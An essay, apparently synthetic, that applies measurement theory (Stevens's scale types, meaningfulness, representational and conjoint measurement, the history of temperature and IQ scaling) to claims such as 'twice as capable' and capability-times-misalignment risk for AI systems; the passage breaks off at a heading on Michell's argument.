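# Can intelligence and alignment be measured on scales that support arithmetic?

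## Types of scale and the arithmetic each one allows

Measurement theory studies how numbers can represent the properties of things, and which calculations with those numbers still carry information about the things. It grew out of physics and psychology, but claims about artificial intelligence also depend on it. People say that one AI model is twice as capable as another, where capability means what a system can do when it tries, or that AI progress has doubled in speed. Some calculate the risk from a system as its capability multiplied by its misalignment, which is the degree to which its aims and conduct depart from what a stated person or group wants of it.

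These claims need different kinds of scale. "Twice as capable" makes sense only if the scale has a true zero. "Doubled in speed" doesn't require a true zero, but equal steps on the scale must represent equal amounts of progress. The product needs a true zero and a fixed exponent for each factor. In every case, it also matters whether the arithmetic applies to the attribute, which is the property one wants to measure (such as mathematical ability), or only to a test score.

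### Scale types and meaningful statements

The usual vocabulary for types of scale comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question. Its 19 members debated for seven years, with a numerical scale of loudness as their test case, and ended as divided as they began. One member argued that a numerical law of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what it would mean to add two sensations together. Stevens (1946), who had helped build the loudness scale, replied for the psychologists in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. In his account, different rules produce different kinds of scale, and the kind depends on how far one can change the numbers without losing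 any of the information on the scale. A change that loses none is called a permissible transformation.

Ranking minerals by which scratches which gives an ordinal scale. The numbers 1, 2, 3 work as well as 1, 50, 51, because a scratch test doesn't measure how much harder one mineral is than the next. A thermometer gives an interval scale. Equal steps on it correspond to equal expansions of a liquid, so we can compare differences, but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Calendar dates also form an interval scale. Length, mass and duration are measured on ratio scales, because they have a real zero and only the unit is a convention. A count has no conventional zero or unit, so seven people in a room are seven under any system of units. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) classify counting as an absolute scale in *Basic Measurement Theory*, and probability is also on an absolute scale.

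A log-interval scale, a less familiar type, allows its numbers to be multiplied by a positive constant and raised to a positive power. The size of balls is an example if "size" can mean width, surface area or volume. All three measures put the balls in the same order, but a ball twice as wide has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, so "twice as big" has no settled meaning. If a large ball exceeds a middle one by the same factor as the middle one exceeds a small one, that remains true under all three measures. Stevens added this type to his list later and remarked in 1959 that "apparently it has never been put to use". Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, think he misread classical physics, which has many log-interval scales that physicists treat as ratio scales by settling on an exponent.

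| Scale | Permissible transformation | Example | A claim that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving change | Hardness of minerals | This stone is harder than that one |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Today's rise was twice yesterday's |
| Log-interval | x → sxʳ, with s, r > 0 | Size of a ball, measure unspecified | Two successive growth factors were equal |
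| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass, duration | This rod is twice as long as that one |
| Absolute | None | A count, a probability | There are seven people in the room |

Stevens also put a nominal scale below the ordinal one. Its numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, so you can replace them with any others as long as different things still have different numbers.

Suppes and Zinnes call a statement about measured values meaningful if and only if no permissible transformation of those values changes whether it is true. In their example, the temperature reached 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15, so "today was 1.10 times as hot" depends on the temperature scale and is meaningless in this technical sense. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit,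 the first rise is 0.95 of the second, and it is still 0.95 of the second in Celsius. The ratio of two differences is therefore meaningful on an interval scale, even though the ratio of two values is not.

A meaningful statement can still be false, and "today's Fahrenheit figure is 1.10 times yesterday's" can be true even though its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Narens and Luce call it unclear when invariance of this kind is an adequate criterion for meaningfulness, and what should replace it where it is not. It is a reasonable minimum for the claims at issue here, because a conclusion that flips when the scale is relabeled without losing information depends on the choice of labels.

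### Averages, rates, products and powers

Suppose an examiner grades two answers from each of two AI systems. The first system gets 1 and 9, and the second gets 4 and 5, so the first has the higher mean, 5 to 4.5. If the grades express only order, the examiner could equally have reported their square roots, which preserve that order. The first system would then have 1 and 3, and the second 2 and about 2.24. The second system would now have the higher mean, about 2.12 to 2, with no new information about the answers.

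On an interval scale, the order of two means cannot reverse, because multiplying every grade by a positive number a and adding b changes both means in the same way. This is why it is meaningful to say that January was colder on average than February. (Benchmark averages raise a further difficulty because they pool several tests, each with its own unit.) Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, points out that even on an ordinal scale, the order of two means survives every order-preserving change for some sets of data, and that in those cases one group dominates the other across the whole range. For example, if the first system had received 4 and 9 and the second 4 and 5, no relabelling that preserved the order of the grades could have given the first system the lower mean.

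An ordinal scale cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. If the best model scores 10, 20 and 40 in successive years, the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. The base-ten logarithms of those scores are 1, 1.30 and 1.60, which rise steadily. The square roots of the logarithms are 1, 1.14 and 1.27, which rise by a smaller amount the second time. All three versions rank the models in the same order, and an ordinal scale records only that order. The common argument that progress is accelerating because a chart curves upwards therefore fails when the scores are ordinal.

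The argument works if the scores are on an interval scale, which allows every score x to be replaced by ax + b, where a is positive. The b cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the two gains become 10a and 20a, and the second is still twice the first. Because time has a ratio scale, the yearly rates can be compared too. This is why "twice as fast" requires less of a scale than "twice as capable". For example, adding 100 to every score changes 10, 20 and 40 to 110, 120 and 140. The second gain is still twice the first, but the last model's score drops from four times the first model's to about 1.27 times.

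The "speed" of progress can mean points gained per year or percentage growth per year, and a better scale does not remove this ambiguity. If yearly scores are 10, 20 and 40, speed doubles in the first sense and stays constant in the second. Both senses are meaningful on a ratio scale. On a log-interval scale, only comparisons of growth are meaningful. Cubing the scores makes them multiply by eight each year instead of two, but growth is still steady, and a doubling of the logarithmic growth rate would still be a doubling. On an interval scale, only comparisons of points gained are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score leaves the gains at 10 and 20 points, but changes the percentage growth from 100 per cent in both years to 9 per cent and then 17 per cent. Anyone who says that progress has doubled in speed should therefore specify both the scale and the sense of speed.

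When systems are ranked by the product of two scores, the ranking can depend on where each scale puts its zero. Suppose one system has capability 1 and misalignment 10, and another has capability 4 and misalignment 3. If risk is the product, the first scores 10 and the second 12, so the second ranks as more dangerous. But if capability is measured on an interval scale, its zero is arbitrary, so we can add 5 to both capability scores without changing what they represent. The products become 60 and 27, and the first system ranks as more dangerous.

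Ratio scales solve this problem. A change of unit in either factor multiplies every product by the same constant, so the order and ratios of the products stay the same. Suppes and Zinnes begin their chapter with a related puzzle about why science teachers forbid pupils to add height to weight but require them to multiply velocity by time. The reason is that a change of units factors out of a product but not out of a sum. Log-interval scales are not enough, because they also allow values to be squared. If the misalignment figures are squared and capability is left unchanged, the two systems score 100 and 36 instead of 10 and 12, which reverses their order. Multiplying the two factors requires knowing how much a tenfold increase in one counts against a tenfold increase in the other, and neither ordinal nor log-interval scales determine that.

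Powers are worse still. Two cubed is 8 and three squared is 9, so the first is smaller. Change the unit of the base, as from centimetres to millimetres, and the comparison is between 20 cubed, which is 8,000, and 30 squared, which is 900. The order has reversed on a ratio scale, the strongest kind that length or mass can offer. Suppes and Zinnes have a simpler case, the statement that one length exceeds the square of another. Three metres against two metres gives 3 against 4, and the statement is false; in kilometres it is 0.003 against 0.000004, and the statement is true. If every system has the same exponent the trouble disappears, because the unit again comes out as a common factor. If the exponent varies from system to system, the base needs an absolute scale, and the exponent needs a true zero. (Lower both exponents in the first example by one, and 2 squared beats 3.)

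### Football numbers and raffle tickets

Stevens also drew up a table of the statistics that each type of scale permits, which textbooks copied. It allows means and standard deviations only for interval and ratio scales. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, observes that most researchers and students in psychology still learn these rules. Stevens himself was less strict than his followers. He granted that most scales in psychology, including intelligence tests, are ordinal and that averaging their scores is "illegal", but he allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for doing it because it often leads to useful results. He warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

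Many statisticians thought the rules were a mistake. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), the best-known attack, is a two-page parable about a retired professor who sells shirt numbers to the university's football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low, so the professor consults a statistician, who takes the mean of the freshmen's numbers and tests it against the mean of the whole stock. The professor objects that the numbers are only names and cannot be averaged. The statistician replies that this doesn't affect the test, and tells him to draw repeated samples from the machine and see how often the mean comes out as low as the freshmen's. It almost never does. The mean, which the rules forbid for such numbers, has revealed that somebody tampered with the machine.

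*A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) gives an answer that seems right. The test supports a conclusion about the machine, not the players, and the numbers are nominal only as labels for players. As evidence of how strongly the machine favours low numbers, their mean lies on an interval scale. The argument is that drawing alternately from two biased machines gives a mean halfway between theirs, just as mixing equal volumes of water gives a temperature halfway between theirs. The same digits therefore carry two attributes, on two types of scale, and the statistician's question was about the machine's bias. Concluding from the mean that freshmen were less distinct from one another than sophomores would have been meaningless, however large the sample. Zand Scholten and Borsboom add that Lord, in a rarely cited follow-up a year later,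 agreed that a scale-free conclusion about an ordinal property calls for ordinal methods.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, generalise the complaint with a true story. Reception organisers handed out raffle tickets in order of arrival, starting from 1, and number 126 won. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats 126 as a name. She then said that there did not seem to be 126 people present, which treats it as a count. A man with ticket 56 realised that he had come too early, and with some data on arrivals he could have used the 70-ticket gap to work out how much too early. They conclude that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, and so is not a property of data. They also object that percentages fit none of Stevens's types, because they are fixed at both ends, and that one can measure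 the same process by its duration or its velocity and get different statistics.

Much of this is correct, but it is less damaging than they suppose. A percentage of a stated set of problems fits the absolute scale, which Stevens's four types left out. The raffle ticket shows that one number can stand for several attributes, which the theory after Stevens allows. The point about duration is a stronger objection. Suppose one system takes 1 hour and 9 hours on two jobs, and a second takes 4 and 5. The second system is quicker by mean duration, at 4.5 hours to 5, but the first is quicker by mean speed, at about 0.56 jobs per hour to 0.23. Hours and jobs per hour are both ratio scales, so scale type doesn't determine which mean to use. Anyone comparing the systems has to say whether the question is about total waiting time or something else.

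The remaining dispute is over scales that are only approximately interval. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the statistician John Tukey, who objected that the rules treat a scale with slightly unequal steps as merely ordinal, which discards most of its useful information. His criticism seems fair. If each of the examiner's grades lay within 0.2 of its value on some true interval scale, the two means could each be off by at most 0.2, so a lead of 0.5 would still be a lead on the true scale.

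Suppes and Zinnes sketch how one could show that an ordinal scale is approximately interval. Suppose a judge can compare any two gaps between objects but can say only which is wider. If three objects have the values 1, 1.5 and 3, the third value could be anything above 2 without changing those judgements. With twenty or more objects, and no gap wildly out of line with the others, the judgements confine every value to a narrow band. Without such evidence, calling an ordinal scale "roughly interval" is unsupported.

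The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Velleman and Wilkinson want analysts to compute first and then check whether the conclusion presupposes a scale that the data could plausibly have. Hand, starting from the opposite side, distinguishes the requirements for calculating a statistic from those for interpreting it, and applies the test of meaningfulness to the statement someone makes with the statistic, not to the statistic itself. A person may average any numbers, but the scale type matters when they say what the average shows about an attribute.

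### From the score to the trait, and from the trait to what matters

If one system solves 40 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and another solves 20 per cent, the first has solved twice as many. Counts are on an absolute scale, so no relabelling can change this ratio. Concluding that the first system is "twice as capable" takes two more steps, which fail for different reasons.

The first step goes from the score to the trait it tests, here mathematical ability, and a ratio scale for the score does not guarantee one for the trait. Scores of 40 and 20 out of 100 give a ratio of 2 by problems solved, 2.67 by the odds of success (40 to 60 against 20 to 80), and 1.33 by problems failed (80 against 60). All three ratios summarise the same results, and the results don't show which measure is proportional to ability. Hand discusses the same difficulty with hunger, which psychologists have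 measured by the amount of food an animal eats. The amount of food has a ratio scale, but its logarithm is just as defensible a measure of hunger, so the amount eaten measures hunger on an ordinal scale at best.

Arithmetic that is valid for an observed quantity can also be valid for the attribute it is meant to measure, when a law connects the two. A kitchen scale measures the stretch of a spring, which is a good measure of weight because physicists can establish weight independently and know that springs stretch in proportion to it. Suppes and Zinnes call such a device a validated instrument. They class mental tests as "pseudopointer instruments", which give a reading but have no independently established quantity for it to match, although they add that the wide use of such tests counts against dismissing them. On what Hand calls the operational view, the attribute is whatever the procedure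 yields, so all the arithmetic is allowed. But "ability" then means performance on that set of problems, marked in that way, and a different set measures something else.

The second step goes from the trait to whatever one cares about, such as usefulness, economic value or danger, and it would remain even if someone completed the first step perfectly. Temperature counted from absolute zero, for example, has a ratio scale, with a unit and a law behind it that no mental test can match. On that scale, water at 80 degrees Celsius is about 13 per cent hotter than water at 40, yet water at 40 degrees is safe to bathe in and water at 80 scalds. Likewise, doubling a system's mathematical ability, if there were such a thing, might double its value to a laboratory, or might make little difference until the system could prove new theorems and a great difference after that. Finding out which requires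 evidence on how the trait produces its effects, with the effects measured on a scale of their own.

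## How a quantity is shown to exist

Physicists can establish weight without a spring by placing objects on a beam balance and seeing which pan drops. They find that combining objects on one pan works like adding numbers. The representational theory of measurement generalizes this procedure into a test of whether an attribute is a quantity. It treats a scale as a mapping from objects to numbers, in which observable relations among the objects (this one is heavier, those two together balance that one) correspond to relations among the numbers. A proposed scale needs two proofs. A representation theorem proves that the mapping exists if the observations satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. A uniqueness theorem proves how far two such mappings can differ, which determines the permissible transformations and therefore the type of scale.

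The theory took most of a century to develop, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. In 1887 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked under what conditions numbers can express relations among real objects. The mathematician Otto Hölder answered with axioms and formal proofs in 1901, and in 1920 the physicist Norman Campbell argued that direct measurement needs a physical operation that works like addition. *A Hundred Years of Numbers* (Diez, 1997) describes their work and Stevens's as complementary, since they had worked out what objects must be like to be measured and he had classified the scales. Patrick Suppes began combining the two lines of work in the 1950s. *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume he published in 1971 with David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky, became the standard statement of the theory.

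### Length

Two operations are enough to measure the length of rigid rods. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, and laying rods a and b end to end makes a new rod, written a∘b. *Measurement Theory and Engineering* (Suppes, 2009) gives the axioms these operations must satisfy.

| Axiom | What it requires of rods |
|---|---|
| Weak order | Any two rods compare, and if a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c |
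| Associativity | a∘(b∘c) matches (a∘b)∘c, so grouping makes no difference |
| Monotonicity | a is at least as long as b exactly when a∘c is at least as long as b∘c |
| Archimedean condition | If a is longer than b, some number of copies of a, plus any rod c, will reach the same number of copies of b plus any rod d |
| Positivity | a∘b is longer than a |

Numbers are assigned to lengths by choosing a short rod as a unit and counting how many copies of it, laid end to end, match rod a. If seven copies fall short and eight overshoot, the length is between 7 and 8 units, and a shorter unit gives a narrower range. The Archimedean condition guarantees that the count ends. Associativity and monotonicity ensure that the length of a∘b is the length of a plus the length of b.

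Changing the unit multiplies every length by the same number, and no other change to the numbers preserves addition. If 5 is added to every length, rods of 2 and 3 become 7 and 8, which sum to 15, but the rod made by joining them goes from 5 to 10. Squaring also fails, because 4 and 9 sum to 13, while the joined rod becomes 25. Length therefore has a ratio scale, and "twice as long as this rod" has a physical meaning, which is as long as two rods of this length laid end to end.

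The one convention here is to represent joining by addition. If we replace every length x with 2 to the power x, the rods of 2 and 3 become 4 and 8, the joined rod becomes 32, and joining is represented by multiplication. Suppes remarks that mathematics gives no basis for preferring one representation to the other. Both represent the same fact, that two rods together match a third.

It makes little sense to ask whether an attribute is additive without specifying how the objects are joined. For example, the resistances of two electrical resistors add when the resistors are connected end to end. If they are connected side by side, the total resistance is lower than that of either resistor alone, and what adds is their conductance, the reciprocal of resistance.

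### Joining AI systems

If intelligence had an operation like this, "twice as capable" would mean "as capable as two copies of the weaker system joined together". AI systems can be joined in several ways, and simple invented figures are enough to check each way against the axioms. The tasks in these examples are all of one narrow kind, so that the order of the systems is not in dispute.

If one copy of a model sorts 100 documents an hour, two copies working on separate documents sort 200, and all five axioms hold. But this quantity is throughput, which describes how fast the system does work it can already do. The pair's throughput also reflects the owner's decision to rent a second machine, and the second copy does not enable the pair to prove a theorem that one copy cannot.

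If we instead measure ability by the hardest task a system can do, and assume that a pair can do exactly what its stronger member can, the order and associativity conditions still hold but the others fail. Positivity fails because adding a second copy of a system does not increase ability. Monotonicity fails because two systems of unequal ability become equal when each is paired with the same stronger system. The Archimedean condition fails because no number of copies of a weak system can match a strong one.

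Suppose a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a checker can recognise a right answer, and the model solves a certain problem in 20 per cent of attempts. Two independent attempts both fail 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, so the pair succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Because the chances of failure multiply, their logarithms add. With the sign reversed, these logarithms satisfy all five axioms for chances strictly between 0 and 1. They therefore form a ratio scale, on which a model that succeeds in 36 per cent of single attempts scores exactly twice as high as one that succeeds in 20 per cent.

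This is the best case for "twice as capable" that joining offers, but it is limited because the ratio applies to only one problem. On another, where the two models succeed 50 and 10 per cent of the time, the stronger matches between six and seven copies of the weaker. Where the weaker never succeeds, no number of copies can match the stronger. If copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, their attempts are not independent, and the calculation is wrong even for a single problem. The scale measures a real difference between systems, expressed as the number of attempts it saves.

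Combining different agents into teams raises a difficulty that combining rods doesn't, because agents' skills can overlap. Suppose agent A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, agent B solves 4 and 5, and agent C solves the same problems as A. Alone, A beats B by three problems to two, but A and C together still solve three, while B and C solve five. The order reverses, which violates monotonicity. (Suppes's axioms for sets of objects avoid this by applying monotonicity only when the added objects are in neither set.) If the agents instead work in a chain, where each must complete its own stage, two agents with success rates of 90 and 80 per cent have a team success rate of 72 per cent, lower than either agent's own. In this case proneness to failure adds up, much as electrical resistance does in series. A team's score therefore depends on how the team is organised as well as on its members.

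Majority voting is not associative. If independent copies of a model answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of nine is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If the same nine vote in threes and the three winning answers then vote, the result is right 71.6 per cent of the time. Majority voting also violates positivity, because adding voters can lower accuracy. Three copies that are each right 40 per cent of the time are right only 35.2 per cent of the time when they vote, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time falls to 79.2 per cent when two 60 per cent models get equal votes. Weighting votes by reliability prevents the second loss, but then the strong model decides every vote and the group does exactly as well as that model alone. A group's score depends on the voting rule and the number of voters, so it can't be a measure of the system.

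The remaining candidate is more computing time. Hours of computing time satisfy the axioms, but the ability they produce does not necessarily do so. If a model's score rises by five points whenever its computing time doubles, the second hour adds five points, and the next two hours together add only five more. An evaluator could still measure how many hours system A needs to match one hour of system B on a given task. This gives a ratio of resources for that task, though on some tasks A may never match B.

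So ordinary ways of combining AI systems yield ratio scales for output, attempts saved and resources spent, but not for ability across tasks. Ability may still be a quantity, as temperature is, even though combining two buckets of water at 40 degrees does not make one bucket at 80. Campbell accepted such attributes as "derived" quantities when a law tied them to quantities that do add. He rejected the measurement of sensation because he found neither a way of combining sensations nor a sufficiently universal law.

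### Measuring two factors at once

In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey published additive conjoint measurement, a way to show that a quantity exists without meeting Campbell's demand. It applies when two factors jointly produce a result and observers can rank the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, whose temperature and pressure together determine its volume. For AI, the factors could be a system's ability and a task's ease, and the result the success rate. The aim is to assign a number to each system and to each level of ease so that ranking the combinations by the sum of their two numbers gives the same order as ranking them by success rate.

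Besides a consistent order of results, the method needs four conditions. Independence requires that if one system does better than another at some level of ease, it does at least as well at every other level. It also requires that if some system does better at one level of ease than at another, every other system does at least as well at the first level as at the second. Double cancellation concerns trade-offs between the factors and is easiest to see in a small table. Let a1, a2 and a3 be systems from weakest to strongest, and x1, x2 and x3 be groups of tasks from hardest to easiest. The table's entries are percentages of tasks solved.

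| Passes | x1 (hard) | x2 (medium) | x3 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| a2 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| a3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

System a2 does better on hard tasks (x1) than a1 does on medium ones (x2), 30 to 20. If ability and ease add, the increase in ability from a1 to a2 must be at least as large as the increase in ease from x1 to x2. System a3 also does better on medium tasks than a2 does on easy ones (x3), 80 to 70, so the increase from a2 to a3 must be at least as large as the increase from x2 to x3. Together, these imply that the increase from a1 to a3 is at least as large as the increase from x1 to x3. System a3 must then do at least as well on hard tasks as a1 does on easy ones, and it does, 60 to 40. If the systems are assigned abilities of 0, 3 and 6 and the tasks are assigned eases of 0, 2 and 4, the sums have the same order as the nine entries.

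Now exchange the 60 and the 40.

| Fails | x1 (hard) | x2 (medium) | x3 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| a2 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| a3 | 40 | 80 | 90 |

Stronger systems still do better in every column, and easier tasks still have higher scores in every row, so independence holds. Both premises hold too. But a3 now solves 40 per cent of hard tasks, while a1 solves 60 per cent of easy ones. The two steps in ability therefore add up to less than the two steps in ease, even though each step in ability is worth at least as much as its counterpart in ease. No numbers can satisfy both conditions. Replacing the percentages with their logarithms, or with any other relabelling that preserves their order, would not help, because the test uses only order.

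Passing double cancellation in a single three-by-three table is weak evidence. Ignoring ties, 42 orderings of such a table satisfy independence, and only 6 of them fail double cancellation, so an ordering chosen at random from the 42 would pass six times in seven. Larger tables are much less likely to pass by chance.

A pass on a small table doesn't determine the numbers uniquely either. In the table that passes, abilities of 0, 3 and 5.5 fit as well as 0, 3 and 6, so the two gaps in ability need not be equal. The other two conditions remove this ambiguity. Solvability requires that, for any shift in ease, some system's ability exactly offsets it. The Archimedean condition requires that equal steps, however small, eventually add up to more than any system's ability.

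With these in place, the step in ease from x1 to x2 serves as a ruler for ability. A system that does exactly as well on x1 tasks as the weakest system does on x2 tasks is one unit above the weakest. A system that does as well on x1 tasks as this second system does on x2 tasks is two units above the weakest, and so on. Double cancellation ensures that steps in ability that are equal by this ruler are also equal when measured by any other step in ease. Counting the steps between two systems gives their difference in ability. The starting system and the size of the step are arbitrary, so the scale is an interval scale. Ease gets an interval scale too, with its own zero and, as Suppes points out, the same unit.

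On a scale like this, "progress has doubled in speed" would mean that this year's gain in ability offsets twice as much task difficulty as last year's. The scale would not support "twice as capable", because nothing in the table identifies a system with zero ability. Using addition is again a convention, because a product fits the same order as well as a sum does, as long as no factor changes sign. Equal gains in points then become equal percentage growth.

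Passing the test is a demanding requirement for AI. A system that is better at algebra and worse at translation than its rival violates independence as soon as the columns include both, and no choice of numbers can then put the two on one scale. Within a single kind of task the prospects are better, provided that evaluators can vary difficulty finely and over a wide range. Sampling error complicates matters, since a few unlucky answers can reverse two close entries. (The Rasch model, a statistical model of test answers, is on some accounts conjoint measurement with chance built in, and the psychologist Joel Michell complains that his profession has made no serious attempt to test for quantity at all. Both belong to the dispute over human mental ability.)

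### How temperature became a quantity

Temperature is the standard example of an attribute that could at first only be ordered and was later measured on a ratio scale. The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, could compare temperatures but had no degrees, as NIST's *Kelvin* explains. Makers later got numbers by marking shared fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water, and dividing the space between them. But the numbers depended on the liquid in the thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives readings for thermometers that all agree at 0 and 100. When mercury reads 25, 50 and 75, alcohol reads 22, 44 and 70, and water reads 5, 26 and 57. The step from the first reading to the second equals the step from the second to the third by mercury, but by water the second step is about 50% larger.

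Inferring temperature from the height of a liquid requires a law that connects the two, but testing that law seems to require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. AI evaluators face a similar problem when two benchmarks rank the same systems in the same order but space them differently.

Investigators resolved this circularity gradually. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits the chemist Joseph Black with the decisive step. Black's work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish instruments that register differences in temperature from those that register only order. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published tests based on mixing. Equal amounts of water at the two fixed points should settle halfway between them, at 40 on a scale from 0 to 80. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol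 thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. Mixing supplied midpoints, and Suppes proves that midpoints are enough for an interval scale if they satisfy suitable axioms. However, De Luc had to assume that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use until this was settled.

In 1847, Henri Victor Regnault relied on a weaker assumption, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. He therefore required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 and another, made of different glass, read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340. This was a good reason to trust air thermometers,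 but it didn't prove that air expands evenly, because thermometers of another type might have agreed with each other just as well.

Theory gave temperature a ratio scale, with a zero that was no longer set by convention. According to NYU, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a concept of temperature independent of any physical thermometer scale. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?* explains that an ideal gas would shrink to no volume at about −273.15 degrees Celsius, and that the scale starting there is identical to the one Kelvin defined by the work of a perfect heat engine.

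Nobody who helped establish temperature as a quantity began by checking axioms. Critics of the representational theory complain that it describes actual measurement poorly. Baccelli (2018), in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint*, replies that the theory was never meant to describe procedures. Both points seem right. The axioms specify what must be true of a quantity, and the history of temperature shows how people came to have good reasons for believing it. Sherry goes further and argues that temperature is a better model for thinking about mental attributes than measurement theory is.

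Some of what helped establish temperature as a quantity is also available for AI. Evaluators can rank systems within a kind of task. They can also repeat Regnault's check by building several tests to the same recipe and seeing whether the results agree on the differences between systems as well as on their order. They have an advantage over Regnault because they can copy a system exactly and test it again in the same state.

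Intelligence lacks the features that allowed temperature to be measured on more than an ordinal scale. There is no known way to mix two AI systems into one whose ability must lie halfway between theirs. Intelligence also has no counterpart of heat, which bodies exchange and which obeys its own laws, and no theory that fixes a zero. These may yet be found, as they were for temperature after a long wait. But temperature is a famous case because it succeeded, so it may not be typical. The scratch test for mineral hardness, for example, still only ranks minerals.

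### Perrier's programme for AI

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) explicitly proposes applying all this to AI. Perrier thinks AI evaluation consists of disparate practices whose results can't be properly compared, and wants to rebuild it on three foundations. The first is the representational theory, which would determine what type of scale an attribute can have. The second is measure theory, the mathematics behind probability, which would supply a common language. The third combines metrology, the science of measuring instruments and standards, with psychometrics, its counterpart for mental tests. Metrology would cover hardware, and psychometrics would cover traits that evaluators can only infer from behaviour.

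The most useful idea is a rule that anyone who reports a measurement must declare four things: the objects and their observed relations, the system of numbers, the mapping from one to the other, and the transformations that leave the information intact. Under this rule, the claim that "model A is twice as capable as model B" would need observations that are preserved only when the numbers are multiplied by a constant. A benchmark score does not provide such observations for ability, so anyone making the claim would have to name a way of combining models, or a law, that does.

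Perrier also sorts some existing measures by scale type. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal, while training time and energy use have ratio scales. Perrier groups parameter counts with these, although a count is strictly on an absolute scale. The only interval example is a "hypothetical" capability score from a statistical model of test answers. This represents the field fairly, since the well-established ratio scales all measure resources.

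The paper is an outline and doesn't show that any capability satisfies the axioms for an interval scale. It calls finding the right scale type for each attribute "a major theoretical challenge". It mentions conjoint measurement as a possible tool for trade-offs between performance and efficiency, but doesn't work through a case. Perrier defines an "AI observable" as a measurable function, which is roughly a rule that assigns a number to each state of a system in a way that probability theory can handle. The square or logarithm of a positive measurable function is also measurable, so the definition allows all the relabellings that an ordinal scale permits and doesn't establish whether differences or ratios are meaningful.

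Perrier acknowledges several obstacles. Many systems are closed to outside inspection, and some keep learning while evaluators test them. A system may also excel at some tasks and lag at others, so a single scale of capability might not exist. Evaluators would then have only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. This would rule out arithmetic, and for the unranked pairs, evaluators could not say which system was more capable without specifying the task.

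## Whether human mental ability is a quantity

Since Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first intelligence scale in Paris in 1905, psychologists have disagreed about whether mental abilities can be measured or only ranked. Binet wrote that the scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid over one another as lengths can. He called the result a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) reports that Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined that phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Binet also said that for practical purposes his classification was equivalent to a measure.

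### How IQ gets its intervals

Test makers derive modern IQ scores from ranks. They give the test to a large sample and work out, for each age group, what share of people fall below each raw score. They then find the point on a bell-shaped normal curve that has the same share below it. They set the curve's average to 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 15. A raw score higher than those of 84 per cent of the age group is one standard deviation above average, so it becomes an IQ of 115.

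The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 on an IQ scale are equal in that each covers one standard deviation. They are equal steps in intelligence only if intelligence has a normal distribution on its own proper scale. We can't tell from the scores whether it does, because the scoring procedure produces a bell curve whatever the raw scores look like. In the table below, everyone stays in the same order and only the spacing changes.

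| IQ | Share of people below | Same order, with the value doubling every 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15.9% | 50 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 100 |
| 130 | 97.7% | 400 |
| 145 | 99.9% | 800 |

Someone who moves from 85 to 100 overtakes about sixteen times as many people as someone who moves from 130 to 145. But in the last column, the step from 130 to 145 is eight times as large as the step from 85 to 100.

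A common defence of the normal curve relies on the scale it is meant to justify. The defence is that ability results from many small, independent influences, and that the sum of such influences tends towards a bell shape. This holds only on a scale where the influences add. If each influence raises ability by a percentage instead, the logarithm of ability has the bell shape, and ability itself is spread out as in the last column.

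The claim that one person is "twice as intelligent" as another has even less support. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but if the test's makers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6. An IQ score gives a person's position within a human population. This is one reason Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, object to treating an AI system's score on a human test as a measure of its intelligence.

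### Michell's argument

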